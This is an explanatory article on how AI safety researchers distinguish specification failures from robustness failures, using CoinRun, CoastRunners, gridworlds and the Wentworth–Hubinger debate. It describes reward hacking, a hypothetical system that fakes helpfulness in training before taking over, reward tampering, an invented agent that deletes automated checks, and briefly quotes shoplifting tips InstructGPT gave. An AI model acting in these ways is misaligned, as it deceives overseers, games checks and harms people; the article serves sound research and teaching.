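# Specification failures and robustness failures in AI: where the distinction breaks down

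## What is the difference between a specification failure and a robustness failure?

AI safety researchers commonly sort failures of AI systems into two kinds. In a specification failure, the designers give the system an objective, reward or instruction that does not express what they want. In a robustness failure, the objective is correct, but the system behaves badly in situations unlike those in its training. The diagnosis helps designers decide whether to repair the objective or the training, and it can also affect whom people hold responsible.

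### How a system learns from reward

Both kinds of failure are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical score (the reward) for what it does, and adjusts itself to score higher. In a simple video game called CoinRun, for example, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the version that Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0.

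The rule that assigns those numbers is the reward function, and the score it produces during training is the training reward. In CoinRun, a few lines of code compute this score. In other systems, the scores come from people or from a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human judgements to predict how a person would rate a piece of behaviour. The intended goal is whatever the designers want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. In CoinRun, they want the agent to fetch the coin.

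The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes (the pixels on the screen) to what it does (the next move). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes training as a form of search through possible policies for one that maximizes expected reward. The search relies only on the training distribution, the range of situations that come up during training. A program generates the CoinRun levels, so the agent meets a wide variety of layouts and cannot succeed by memorizing a few. But in the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

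Deployment is the use of the finished system, and experimenters imitate it with a test. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those that come later. Langosco and colleagues created one by putting the coin in a random reachable place.

In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on one solution among the many that fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour stand-ins for the intended goal that rely on simpler features or bring reward more often. In a maze game, they also observed the bias in an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem at test time, it chose the gem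 in 89% of the 102 cases counted. It had learned to favour colour over shape, although both had earned the same reward in training.

### The coin and the boat

On the test levels, the CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues interpreted this as a learned goal of moving right. An agent heading for the tall wall at the end of each level would behave in much the same way, so they ran further experiments, which favoured "move right". The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, new agents became far better at going after it.

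CoinRun has become the textbook example of a robustness failure because its reward function was correct throughout. It gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was.

The textbook example of a specification failure comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by finishing quickly. OpenAI used the score as the training reward, assuming it would reflect progress towards the finish. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players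 on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track.

Clark and Amodei report that circling earned a higher score than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so the agent had made no mistake about its reward, and this was a specification failure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming* (2020), describe the targets as a shaping reward, which designers add to make learning easier by rewarding steps towards a goal, and point out that bad shaping can change which policy is best. They call the general pattern specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Others call it reward hacking. They attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm may even make the problem worse, because it can find an intricate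 exploit that a weaker one would miss.

Both cases are easy to classify because a short program computes the reward, and anyone can run that program on a situation that never came up in training. With the coin in the middle of a level, the program still awards 10 for the coin and nothing for reaching the far wall, so the fault is in the learned policy. In the boat race, the program awards more for circling than for racing, so the fault is in the reward. Nobody disputes what the designers of either system wanted, which also makes the cases easier to classify.

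In a small enough world, one can calculate the best possible policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises in reinforcement learning, does this for a simulated world with pits that the agent is meant to avoid. When the reward for falling into a pit is set at +20, the best policy is to head for the nearest pit, and the learning agent did so in all ten runs. The reward was wrong, and the agent optimised it well. At +5 the agent also went for the pit, but pit-seeking only becomes optimal at about 7.8, so the agent had failed to find a better policy. The two agents look identical from their behaviour alone, and *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the +5 case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. It is not a robustness failure either, since the agent failed in the same world in which it had trained. Poor learning is a third possibility, and one has to rule it out before asking whether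 a failure is one of specification or robustness.

### Where the division comes from

The distinction took its current form at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2017 and 2018. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, illustrates eight safety problems with a set of test environments, none larger than ten cells by ten. Each environment has a reward function, $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function, $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and scores it on what the designers want, including safety. Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem if $R$ and $R^*$ are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

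One of the environments is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points each time it drives clockwise onto an arrow tile, while $R^*$ measures its net clockwise progress around the track. By stepping back and forth on a single arrow, the agent can collect as much reward as it would by driving a full lap, without making any net progress. Since $R$ and $R^*$ differ, this is a specification problem. In another environment, the agent must reach a goal on the far side of a lava lake, and the test shifts the crossing by one cell. There $R$ and $R^*$ agree, so an agent that walks into the lava has a robustness problem.

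Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning algorithms of the time on these environments. With some tuning, both learned to maximize the visible reward quite well. Both struggled to get the maximum return in the robustness environments and scored poorly on the hidden $R^*$ in the specification environments. The researchers expected the specification result and concede that one could call it unfair to judge an agent by a function it never observes.

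Their robustness group was wider than the definition at the head of this section. It included agents that modify themselves, agents facing an adversary, and accidents during learning. The more serious limitation is that $R^*$ existed only because the researchers had written it. In real applications, they say, the desired behaviour defines $R^*$ only implicitly, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. This makes the rule, which is exact in a toy world, much harder to apply elsewhere.

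In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's new safety blog with a post that sorted technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, adopted the scheme and described specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same grouping in its briefs on AI safety. Assurance is the work of overseeing a system rather than a cause of failure, so discussions of what went wrong usually mention only the other two.

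Ortega and colleagues also offered a more precise way to draw the distinction. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) follows them in separating three objectives. The ideal objective ("wishes") is the hypothetical one that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective ("blueprint") is the one they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective ("behaviour") is the one that best describes what the system does. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* separates nearly the same three levels for a policy audience. They apply to the two games as follows.

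| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Finish the race quickly | Collect the coin |
| Design objective | Points for hitting targets | 10 for the coin, 0 for anything else |
| Revealed objective | Hit targets again and again | Go to the right-hand end |

In CoastRunners the mismatch is between the ideal and design objectives. Many researchers call this outer misalignment, and it corresponds to a specification failure. In CoinRun the ideal and design objectives agree, but the revealed objective differs from them. This is usually called inner misalignment, and robustness failures fall under it. Observers infer the revealed objective from behaviour, and several objectives may fit the same behaviour. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fits "collect the coin" just as well as "go right". Shah and colleagues therefore treat a goal as relative to a particular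 setting and say that no unique revealed objective exists.

The 2017 rule sorts test problems, putting each into exactly one class before anyone has trained an agent on it. The three objectives instead describe a system after training, and a system can show both mismatches at once.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent kept its skill in a new situation but used it to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and treat it as a specific kind of robustness failure.

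Their definition starts with training, which selects a function $f_\theta$ according to how well it scores on the training data. Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well in training yet behave differently on the test data. Inductive bias and chance, such as the random numbers with which training begins, determine which one training selects. So far, this description covers any failure to generalize.

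To single out goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues add two notions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in that setting if one can view the behaviour as doing the corresponding task well, with no further tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

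- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional.

They use a single agent to show how this differs from a plain loss of competence. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It failed to generalize, but showed no sign of pursuing a goal. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully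 followed it past every obstacle and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Safety researchers single out this category mainly because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one.

Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction with probabilities. For any course of behaviour $\tau$, they compare two explanations. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward, with probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averaged over possible rewards. The other treats it as a device following some fixed rule, with probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averaged over possible rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Shah and colleagues also require that the model could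 have achieved the intended goal, and their definition does not depend on reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked arithmetic problems, each containing exactly two unknown quantities to ask the user about. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still generated a question for the user first, about the value of 6.

### The division today

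The two-way division remains in official use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation to explain how misalignment can arise. More than 100 experts helped to produce this survey of the evidence, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Its example of misgeneralisation is the coin. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drew the same division but reported little evidence at that point that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

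People who use the distinction do not always treat the two failures as mutually exclusive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, separates the two because their technical solutions tend to look very different, but says that in practice they often interact and amplify each other.

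Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* traces misspecification largely to under-specification, whereas Shah and colleagues count underspecified feedback as the source of goal misgeneralization. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. On that usage, CoinRun's training levels, which always place the coin at the right-hand end, are part of the specification, so even CoinRun could count as a specification failure.

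## Can we classify a failure by asking what the reward would have said?

In CoinRun and the boat race, anyone can run the reward program on the bad behaviour and see what score it gets. Many researchers use the same method to classify AI failures in general. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set it out step by step in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) as the first of several ways to draw the distinction.

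### The high-score, low-score test

Take a policy that earns high reward in training, put it in a new environment without training it any further, and watch what it does. Ngo lists four possible outcomes:

- The policy behaves incompetently, which is a failure of capability.
- It behaves competently and does what people want, so nothing has gone wrong.
- It behaves competently but badly, and the original training reward gives this behaviour a high score. This is a specification failure.
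- It behaves competently but badly, and the original training reward gives this behaviour a low score. This is goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues use the same criterion to separate the two failures.

Ngo deliberately made the fourth outcome require bad behaviour as well as a low score. Suppose an agent trained on the CoastRunners points system came to a new track and raced to the finish. It would earn few points but do what its designers wanted. Without the requirement of bad behaviour, it would count as misaligned.

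Judging a score to be low also requires a baseline. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless, before opening the last chest. This mostly slowed the agent down rather than reducing the number of chests it opened. Its score was low only compared with what a better policy could have earned.

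### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, tried the distinction on his colleagues in the field with two invented scenarios. Both concern pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A programmer reviews each one and, if satisfied, clicks a button to merge it into the program.

In the first scenario, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests from conversations in which people explain what they need. Programmers merge the requests they judge useful, and the system receives a reward for each merge. Throughout training, they judge every request correctly. After deployment, the system builds human farms, where captive people spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements to the code.

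The second scenario has the same training and the same correct judgements, but this time the system had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, and it was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each scenario was outer misalignment (a specification failure), inner misalignment (in this case goal misgeneralization) or ambiguous. A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment.

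Those answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first plus one possible explanation of how it came about. Someone who is sure that the second is inner misalignment can call the first inner or ambiguous, but not outer.

Ngo's test would not have produced this pattern. It depends only on what the system does after deployment and how the training reward scores it, and both are the same in the two scenarios. It ignores the system's reasons for writing good code during training. The researchers must have used some other rule, and Shah guesses at what it was. They may have answered "outer" when a story focused on the training process and "inner" when it described what was happening inside the model. Or they may have treated deliberate deception as the mark of inner misalignment. The first rule cannot sort most failures, because they involve both a training process that produces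 a bad model and a bad model that then does harm. The second does little to sort catastrophes, which worry Shah most, because he expects the system to deceive people in the vast majority of them.

A more charitable reading is that a researcher might have thought the first scenario ambiguous but more likely to be a specification failure, and rounded the answer off. At least one researcher defended the first answer this way. Shah doubts that this explains the result, because he would expect most of his respondents to find the deceptive story a fairly likely explanation of the first scenario. The quiz was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is evidence about snap judgements rather than considered views, though the respondents worked on the problem full time.

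### One reward, two descriptions

Ngo's test classifies both scenarios the same way, but the classification depends on how we describe the training reward. If we describe it as a reward for how well the code implemented the requested feature, as judged by a programmer, then useless print statements score badly and the farms are a case of goal misgeneralization. If we describe it as a reward for code that a programmer chose to merge, then the farms score very high, because people there merge code all day, and they are a specification failure.

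The programmers merged every useful request and no others, so both descriptions match every reward the system received in training. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training also fitted two descriptions, "collect the coin" and "go right", but here the same ambiguity is in the designers' own reward.

Shah and colleagues had published an earlier version of the story, in which the programmers compare pairs of pull requests and their choices train a reward model. The finished system hacks into financial institutions, steals billions of dollars, bribes people to click "merge" and empties the bank account of anyone who tries to stop it. Shah and colleagues call the story implausible as written but use it to illustrate goal misgeneralization, with "get people to click merge" as the misgeneralized goal. That classification assumes the first description, because under the second the system was trained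 to obtain clicks.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, gives a principled reason to prefer the first description. Reward tampering, in which a policy interferes with the machinery that delivers its reward, can earn a high score whatever the reward function is. If that counted as a flaw in the reward, they point out, almost every reward function would be trivially misspecified. Even CoinRun's would be, since an agent able to overwrite the score in the computer's memory could score highly without collecting coins. They therefore exclude tampering from their definition of misspecification.

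In his own post, Ngo thinks that neither outer nor inner misalignment quite fits tampering, so he gives it its own category. He says manipulating human supervisors could also count as tampering, although for most purposes he would treat it like any other misbehaviour. A system that imprisons its reviewers has surely manipulated them, so the farms could still belong in any of three categories.

### Rewards that nobody gave

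The pull-request case is difficult because the programmers never reviewed code from inside a human farm. To apply the test, someone has to say what reward they would have given, which depends on the situation one imagines. A free programmer who knows the whole story would reject the code, while a prisoner would merge it. A programmer who sees only the code, and not where it came from, would presumably reject it as useless but might well approve a useful pull request from the same system. Once someone chooses one of these situations, the test gives a definite answer, but Shah objects that the facts of the case do not determine which to choose.

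We can often find out what reward a new case would have received by running the original reward program or reward model on it, or by asking the people who gave the ratings. This works well for many ordinary failures. But asking raters means choosing which counterfactual to test, because we have to decide whom to ask and how much to tell them.

The difficulty also arises with real systems. OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that few such questions came up in training, so the model learned to give informative answers whether or not they did harm. If the raters would have marked the shoplifting advice down, this is goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above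 truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the advice, in which case the fault lies in the reward. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear. Even with real raters who understood their job, there may be no single fact about what the reward would have been.

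### Rewards that had no effect

A second objection applies even when it is clear what the reward would have been. Training ended before the new situation arose, so the policy never received that reward and cannot have learned from it.

A small change to CoinRun illustrates this. Suppose two teams train agents on identical levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The first team's program gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin. The second team's program gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end, because a programmer took a shortcut. On these levels, both programs give the same rewards at the same moments, so if the teams also start from the same random numbers, they end up with identical networks. Both teams then move the coin, and both agents run past it. The test classifies the first team's failure as goal misgeneralization and the second's as a specification failure, even though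 the agents, their experience and their behaviour are the same.

One can defend the test as a description of what each team wrote. The second program contains an error that a colleague could have found by reading the code. But the error did not cause the failure, because correcting it would not have changed the agent. Ngo agrees with the general point. He writes that when a policy misbehaves, people intuitively care about the cause, and that without further training in the new environment, the cause cannot depend on how anyone evaluates the old reward there.

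The objection is weaker when a system keeps learning after deployment. Rewards in new situations can then change the policy, though perhaps too late to prevent the first bad act. Ngo expects highly capable systems to keep learning this way.

### Wentworth and Hubinger on what the objective covers

Two years before Ngo's post, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger had disagreed about a closely related matter. Both classified a failure by considering whether the best possible policy under the training objective would do what people want, rather than by scoring the bad behaviour itself. They differed over the range of situations in which that policy has to be the best.

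Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) defines the best policy as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation is an average over the training distribution. Suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly. If that policy is optimal by this formula, then the objective gives its highest score to a bad policy, and the objective is at fault. If the policy is not optimal, the training process has failed to optimize fully. Wentworth concludes that if optimization succeeds, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer failure, that is, a failure of specification.

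Several policies can tie for the highest score, and Wentworth's definition requires all of them to behave well. "Go right" ties with "collect the coin" on the CoinRun training levels, so CoinRun, the textbook robustness failure, is a specification failure under his definition.

He illustrates the argument with evolution, treating reproduction as the objective and the ancestral environment as the training distribution. A desire for birth control did not reduce reproduction in the ancestral environment, where birth control was unavailable, but it does today. Evolution optimized for reproduction in the ancestral environment, which turned out to be a poor proxy for reproduction in the modern one, so birth control is an outer failure. Masturbation was always possible, and Wentworth presumes that it wasted a little effort even in the ancestral environment. A fully optimized human would not do it,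 so he classes it as a true inner failure, the result of incomplete optimization. The biology is guesswork, and one reader suggested that masturbation might have health benefits, but the logic does not depend on the biology being right.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is trying to do what people want. By infinite data he means that the model does as well as possible on every input it encounters, during deployment as well as training. For an agent, this means acting optimally in the environment it actually experiences. That includes CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle, where "go right" is no longer optimal, so CoinRun's reward counts as outer aligned and the failure lies in the learned policy. Hubinger calls this a failure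 of objective robustness and reserves "inner alignment" for models that themselves search for actions that serve some goal.

Wentworth took his formula from a short definition that Hubinger had given in an online discussion, and assumed that the average was over the training distribution. Hubinger replied under Wentworth's post that he had meant an average over all data.

Because of this difference, Wentworth and Hubinger classify Shah's second scenario, in which the system behaves well in order to get through training, in opposite ways. For Wentworth, a deceptive policy that is optimal in training shows that the objective rewards deception, so this is a specification failure. Hubinger holds that deception is never an outer failure, because a deceptive model must eventually misbehave on some input, and with infinite data that input would count against it, so the model would not be optimal.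 His argument assumes that the reward would give the misbehaviour a low score, but a reward for merge clicks would give building the farms a high one.

Ngo objected in the discussion of the post that Wentworth's definition covers too much. Deployment always differs from training in some way, so if every failure that results from a difference counts as a failure of the objective, then in practice nearly every failure does. That includes all the scenarios that worry researchers most, in which a system gains powers it lacked in training. Wentworth answered that the two environments need not be identical. Training only has to produce systems that can withstand the changes that matter, and he thought this achievable.

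Wentworth's own objection to infinite data was that a system trained on every possible input can still fail when the inputs come in different proportions. His example was a system that predicts cancer from medical scans. A scan does not settle the diagnosis, so identical images will sometimes come from patients with cancer and sometimes from patients without it. If a certain image means cancer in 70% of cases at the hospital that supplied the training data but in 30% at another, the best answer is "cancer" at the first and "no cancer" at the second, and more data from the first will not help. Hubinger's definition can deal with this only if the data come from wherever the system will work, which is why he specifies the environment that the agent really experiences.

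The table applies the three definitions to the same cases. For the two evolutionary examples, it treats reproduction as the intended goal. Wentworth classified those two himself, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Case | Ngo's test: score in the new situation | Wentworth: best policies on the training situations | Hubinger: best policies on everything the system meets |
|---|---|---|---|
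| CoinRun | Low: goal misgeneralization | "Go right" is among them: specification failure | They fetch the coin: robustness failure |
| Pull requests, reward for useful code | Low: goal misgeneralization | The farm-builder is among them: specification failure | They write useful code: robustness failure |
| Pull requests, reward for merge clicks | High: specification failure, unless it counts as tampering | The farm-builder is among them: specification failure | They collect clicks by any means: specification failure |
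| Birth control | Low: goal misgeneralization | Wanting it costs nothing: specification failure | They do without it: robustness failure |
| Masturbation | Does not apply, as the behaviour is not new | They do without it: imperfect optimization | They do without it: the learned goals are at fault |

Wentworth classifies the pull requests the same way however one describes the reward. His definition never uses a reward from outside training, so it does not matter what the programmers would have done in the farms. This avoids the problem of undefined rewards, but it also makes CoinRun, the farms and birth control all specification failures, which was Ngo's objection. Hubinger keeps the two kinds of failure separate and so has to deal with undefined rewards. When a reader pressed him on what the "actual" environment of a deployed system was, he conceded that the original reward might not be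 well defined over the whole world. In such situations, he wrote, outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

Much of this dispute was about words, and Wentworth came close to saying so. In an update to his post, he accepted that Hubinger and Ngo's division of the problem was reasonable, but he found their names for the parts misleading. Restated in their terms, his argument was that a system will be aligned if the objective is right, the learned behaviour generalizes and the optimization is complete. This describes what designers need to achieve, but not how to decide which of the three was missing in a particular failure.

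How we classify a failure still depends on how much we expect the objective to cover. Chris Leong makes this explicit in *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, using the example of an AI that might kidnap people. If the system is a general intelligence, people tend to think its reward function should cover kidnapping. If it is a narrow tool, they feel that it should learn to avoid kidnapping without anyone having to mention it. Leong advises deciding first what the reward function should specify and what the training process should handle. The classification follows from that decision, so two people who decide differently can classify the same failure differently even if they agree on all the facts.

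### Where the test works

These problems don't arise in simple cases. When a program computes the reward and the new situation contains the same kinds of things as the old ones, the program determines what the reward would have been, and we have no choice to make. CoinRun with a moved coin and the game of keys and chests are both cases like this. Ngo gives the example of a policy that learned the board game Go against a computer and then plays a human, where winning means the same thing as before. He also thinks the test makes sense when the reward is fairly general, as human evaluation can be. For example, a programmer who has reviewed thousands of pull requests will know how to evaluate the next one, even if it concerns an unfamiliar feature.

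A programmed reward is not enough by itself to classify a failure. In the maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and nothing in the training determined which was the right target. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the agent's preference for the gem goal misgeneralization on the condition that the agent is "meant to collect lines and not gems". The shift is tiny compared with those in real deployment, yet completing the reward already requires a statement of what the designers meant.

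Ngo thinks the same problem gets worse as the shift gets larger. When a policy moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to a very different one, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, even for human evaluators, and the two failures become harder to tell apart. He thinks competent misbehaviour after such large shifts deserves the most concern, so he went on to define the two kinds of failure by their causes.

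## Can we classify it by the quality of the feedback or by its cause?

A policy cannot learn from rewards it never received, so two further tests do not use hypothetical rewards. One is based on the feedback the system received in training, and the other on the cause of the failure.

### The feedback test

In the feedback test, as Shah describes it, a failure is one of specification if the feedback on the actual training data was bad. If the feedback was good and the system still behaves badly in new situations, the failure is one of generalization, which makes it a robustness failure.

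Classifying failures by the quality of the feedback gives the two identical CoinRun agents the same diagnosis. One team rewarded touching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end, but in training both agents received rewards only when they reached the coin, which is what the designers wanted. The feedback was therefore good in both cases. The boat race remains a specification failure, because the agent earned points for circling during training.

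Shah also likes the test because it is closely tied to remedies. If designers find that the feedback was bad, they can repair the process that produced it. If the feedback was good, they can vary the training situations or find another way to change how the system generalizes.

Some hypothetical rewards still matter, because the quality of feedback depends partly on what rewards other actions would have received in the same situation. Suppose the pull-request system had left out a requested feature because the feature would have opened a security hole. If the programmer would have rejected that decision, they were a worse judge than their record of correct approvals suggests.

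### Right actions and right reasons

The test also needs a definition of good feedback, and Shah shows that the choice of definition can reverse the result. Under one definition, feedback is good if it rewards good outputs and does not reward bad ones. The programmers' feedback in both of his pull-request scenarios met that standard, so both scenarios are failures of generalization.

Under a stricter definition, good feedback rewards good outputs only when the system chose them for good reasons. By this standard, the system that wrote useful code to trick its reviewers received bad feedback every time they rewarded it, so its takeover is a specification failure. But almost all the researchers who took Shah's quiz had called that scenario inner misalignment. The other scenario doesn't include the system's reasons, so it is ambiguous under this definition.

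To apply the stricter definition, reviewers would need some way to inspect the model's reasoning, because reading code is not enough. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as well as its actions. If these proposals work, more and more failures will count as failures to penalize undesirable activations. Ngo accepts that the boundary would keep shifting, and he welcomes this because he thinks failures become easier to fix once designers can trace them to the reward. However, the same failure could change category when someone invents a better inspection tool.

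Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the distinction in the discussion of Shah's quiz, but only for feedback that depends on outward behaviour. He defines an outer failure as one where the system does the wrong thing and gets rewarded, or does the right thing and gets punished. In an inner failure, it does the right thing for the wrong reasons and gets rewarded, or the wrong thing for the right reasons and gets punished. Both pull-request scenarios are inner failures by this definition, because training never rewarded the system for acting against the programmers' intention.

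Byrnes has a practical reason for drawing the line there. Suppose a reward already matches the behaviour the designers want. Any other reward based on behaviour alone would sometimes reward the wrong behaviour or fail to reward the right behaviour, so switching to it would seem only to make things worse. The designers would have to change something else, such as the training environment.

Byrnes also thinks that training an AI system on outward behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan. Once feedback takes the system's thoughts into account, he says, the words "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful. He is therefore defending the distinction for a kind of training he would advise against. Shah replied that the distinction could be extended by using the stricter definition of good feedback. His own objection was that most failures will involve a mixture of good and bad feedback,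 and the test sets no threshold for how much bad feedback makes a specification failure.

### The shoplifting answer

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store is a real case of this difficulty. The model suggested picking a quiet part of the store, wrapping food in foil, switching bar codes, and bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3, which OpenAI fine-tuned to make InstructGPT, responded to the same question with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder. Fine-tuning had made the model much better at giving informative answers, and that included its answer to this question.

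The feedback test makes the case easier in one respect, because it depends on what the raters said about the answers they saw, not on what they would have said about the shoplifting answer. OpenAI could in principle look up what they said. If they saw almost no harmful questions, as Shah and colleagues suspect, their feedback was good, and it fitted "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" equally well. The failure would then be one of generalization.

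If the raters did see harmful questions, they may have preferred the harmful answers, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. Those ratings would follow the instruction but conflict with OpenAI's aim of a model that is both helpful and harmless. They should be judged against that aim, because a specification failure is a mismatch with what the designers want. The fault would therefore lie in the instruction rather than with the raters.

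If the ratings on harmful questions were as noisy as one of InstructGPT's developers guessed, the feedback was a mixture of good and bad. Suppose 45 out of 100 such ratings favoured the harmful answer and the other 55 were good. The 45 bad ratings may have made little difference if thousands of ratings on innocent questions were already training the model to be informative. Whether the bad ratings matter therefore depends on what effect they had, not only on how many there were.

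### How many rewards would have to change?

Ngo classifies failures by whether their main cause was incorrect training rewards or inductive bias. He calls this rough, since both contribute to everything a policy does. To make it more precise, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easily corrected examples had a big effect, the failure is clearly one of specification. If the inductive bias towards misbehaviour was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped, it is clearly inner misalignment.

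Ngo expects incorrect rewards to be the main cause more often when the new situation resembles training, and inductive bias when it is very different. He also expects inductive bias to cause more trouble in highly capable systems. Policies with many different bad goals could behave deceptively and earn as much reward as a well-intentioned one, so the rewards would do little to select between them.

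CoinRun fits its expected classification. Changing the rewards on the training levels could hardly have taught the agent to tell the coin from the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a few levels did help, but that changed the situations rather than the reward rule.

The boat race is harder to classify. The agent earned points every time it hit a target, so stopping it from circling would mean changing a huge number of rewards. By that count, it looks like a failure of generalization. Yet a programmer could change all of those rewards with one edit to the scoring program. The test gives the expected answer, a specification failure, only if we count the designers' decisions instead of the rewards that followed from them.

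### When two causes are both necessary

Bad feedback and a distribution shift can combine, as in this invented example. A company trains an agent to handle bugs in programs. For each bug, the agent can either repair the code or delete the automated check that exposed the bug. Reviewers reward the agent when they think the bug is gone.

The training data contain 18,000 repairs and 2,000 deletions. The reviewers judge every repair correctly but mistakenly reward 200 of the deletions. So 1% of the 20,000 labels are wrong, and a deletion earns a reward 10% of the time. The agent learns to choose the option it estimates is more likely to earn a reward. Repairs work on 90% of the training bugs, so it repairs them. After deployment it meets much harder bugs, estimates correctly that a repair would work only 5% of the time, and starts deleting checks.

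| | Familiar bugs (repairs work 90% of the time) | Harder bugs (repairs work 5% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels correct (deletions never earn a reward) | Repairs | Repairs |
| 1% of labels wrong (deletions earn a reward 10% of the time) | Repairs | Deletes checks |

Lawyers call something a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The wrong labels and the harder bugs are both but-for causes of the deletions, because removing either one would have prevented them. The agent's inductive bias is also a but-for cause, since another learner might have treated the 200 rewarded deletions as noise and learned never to delete a check.

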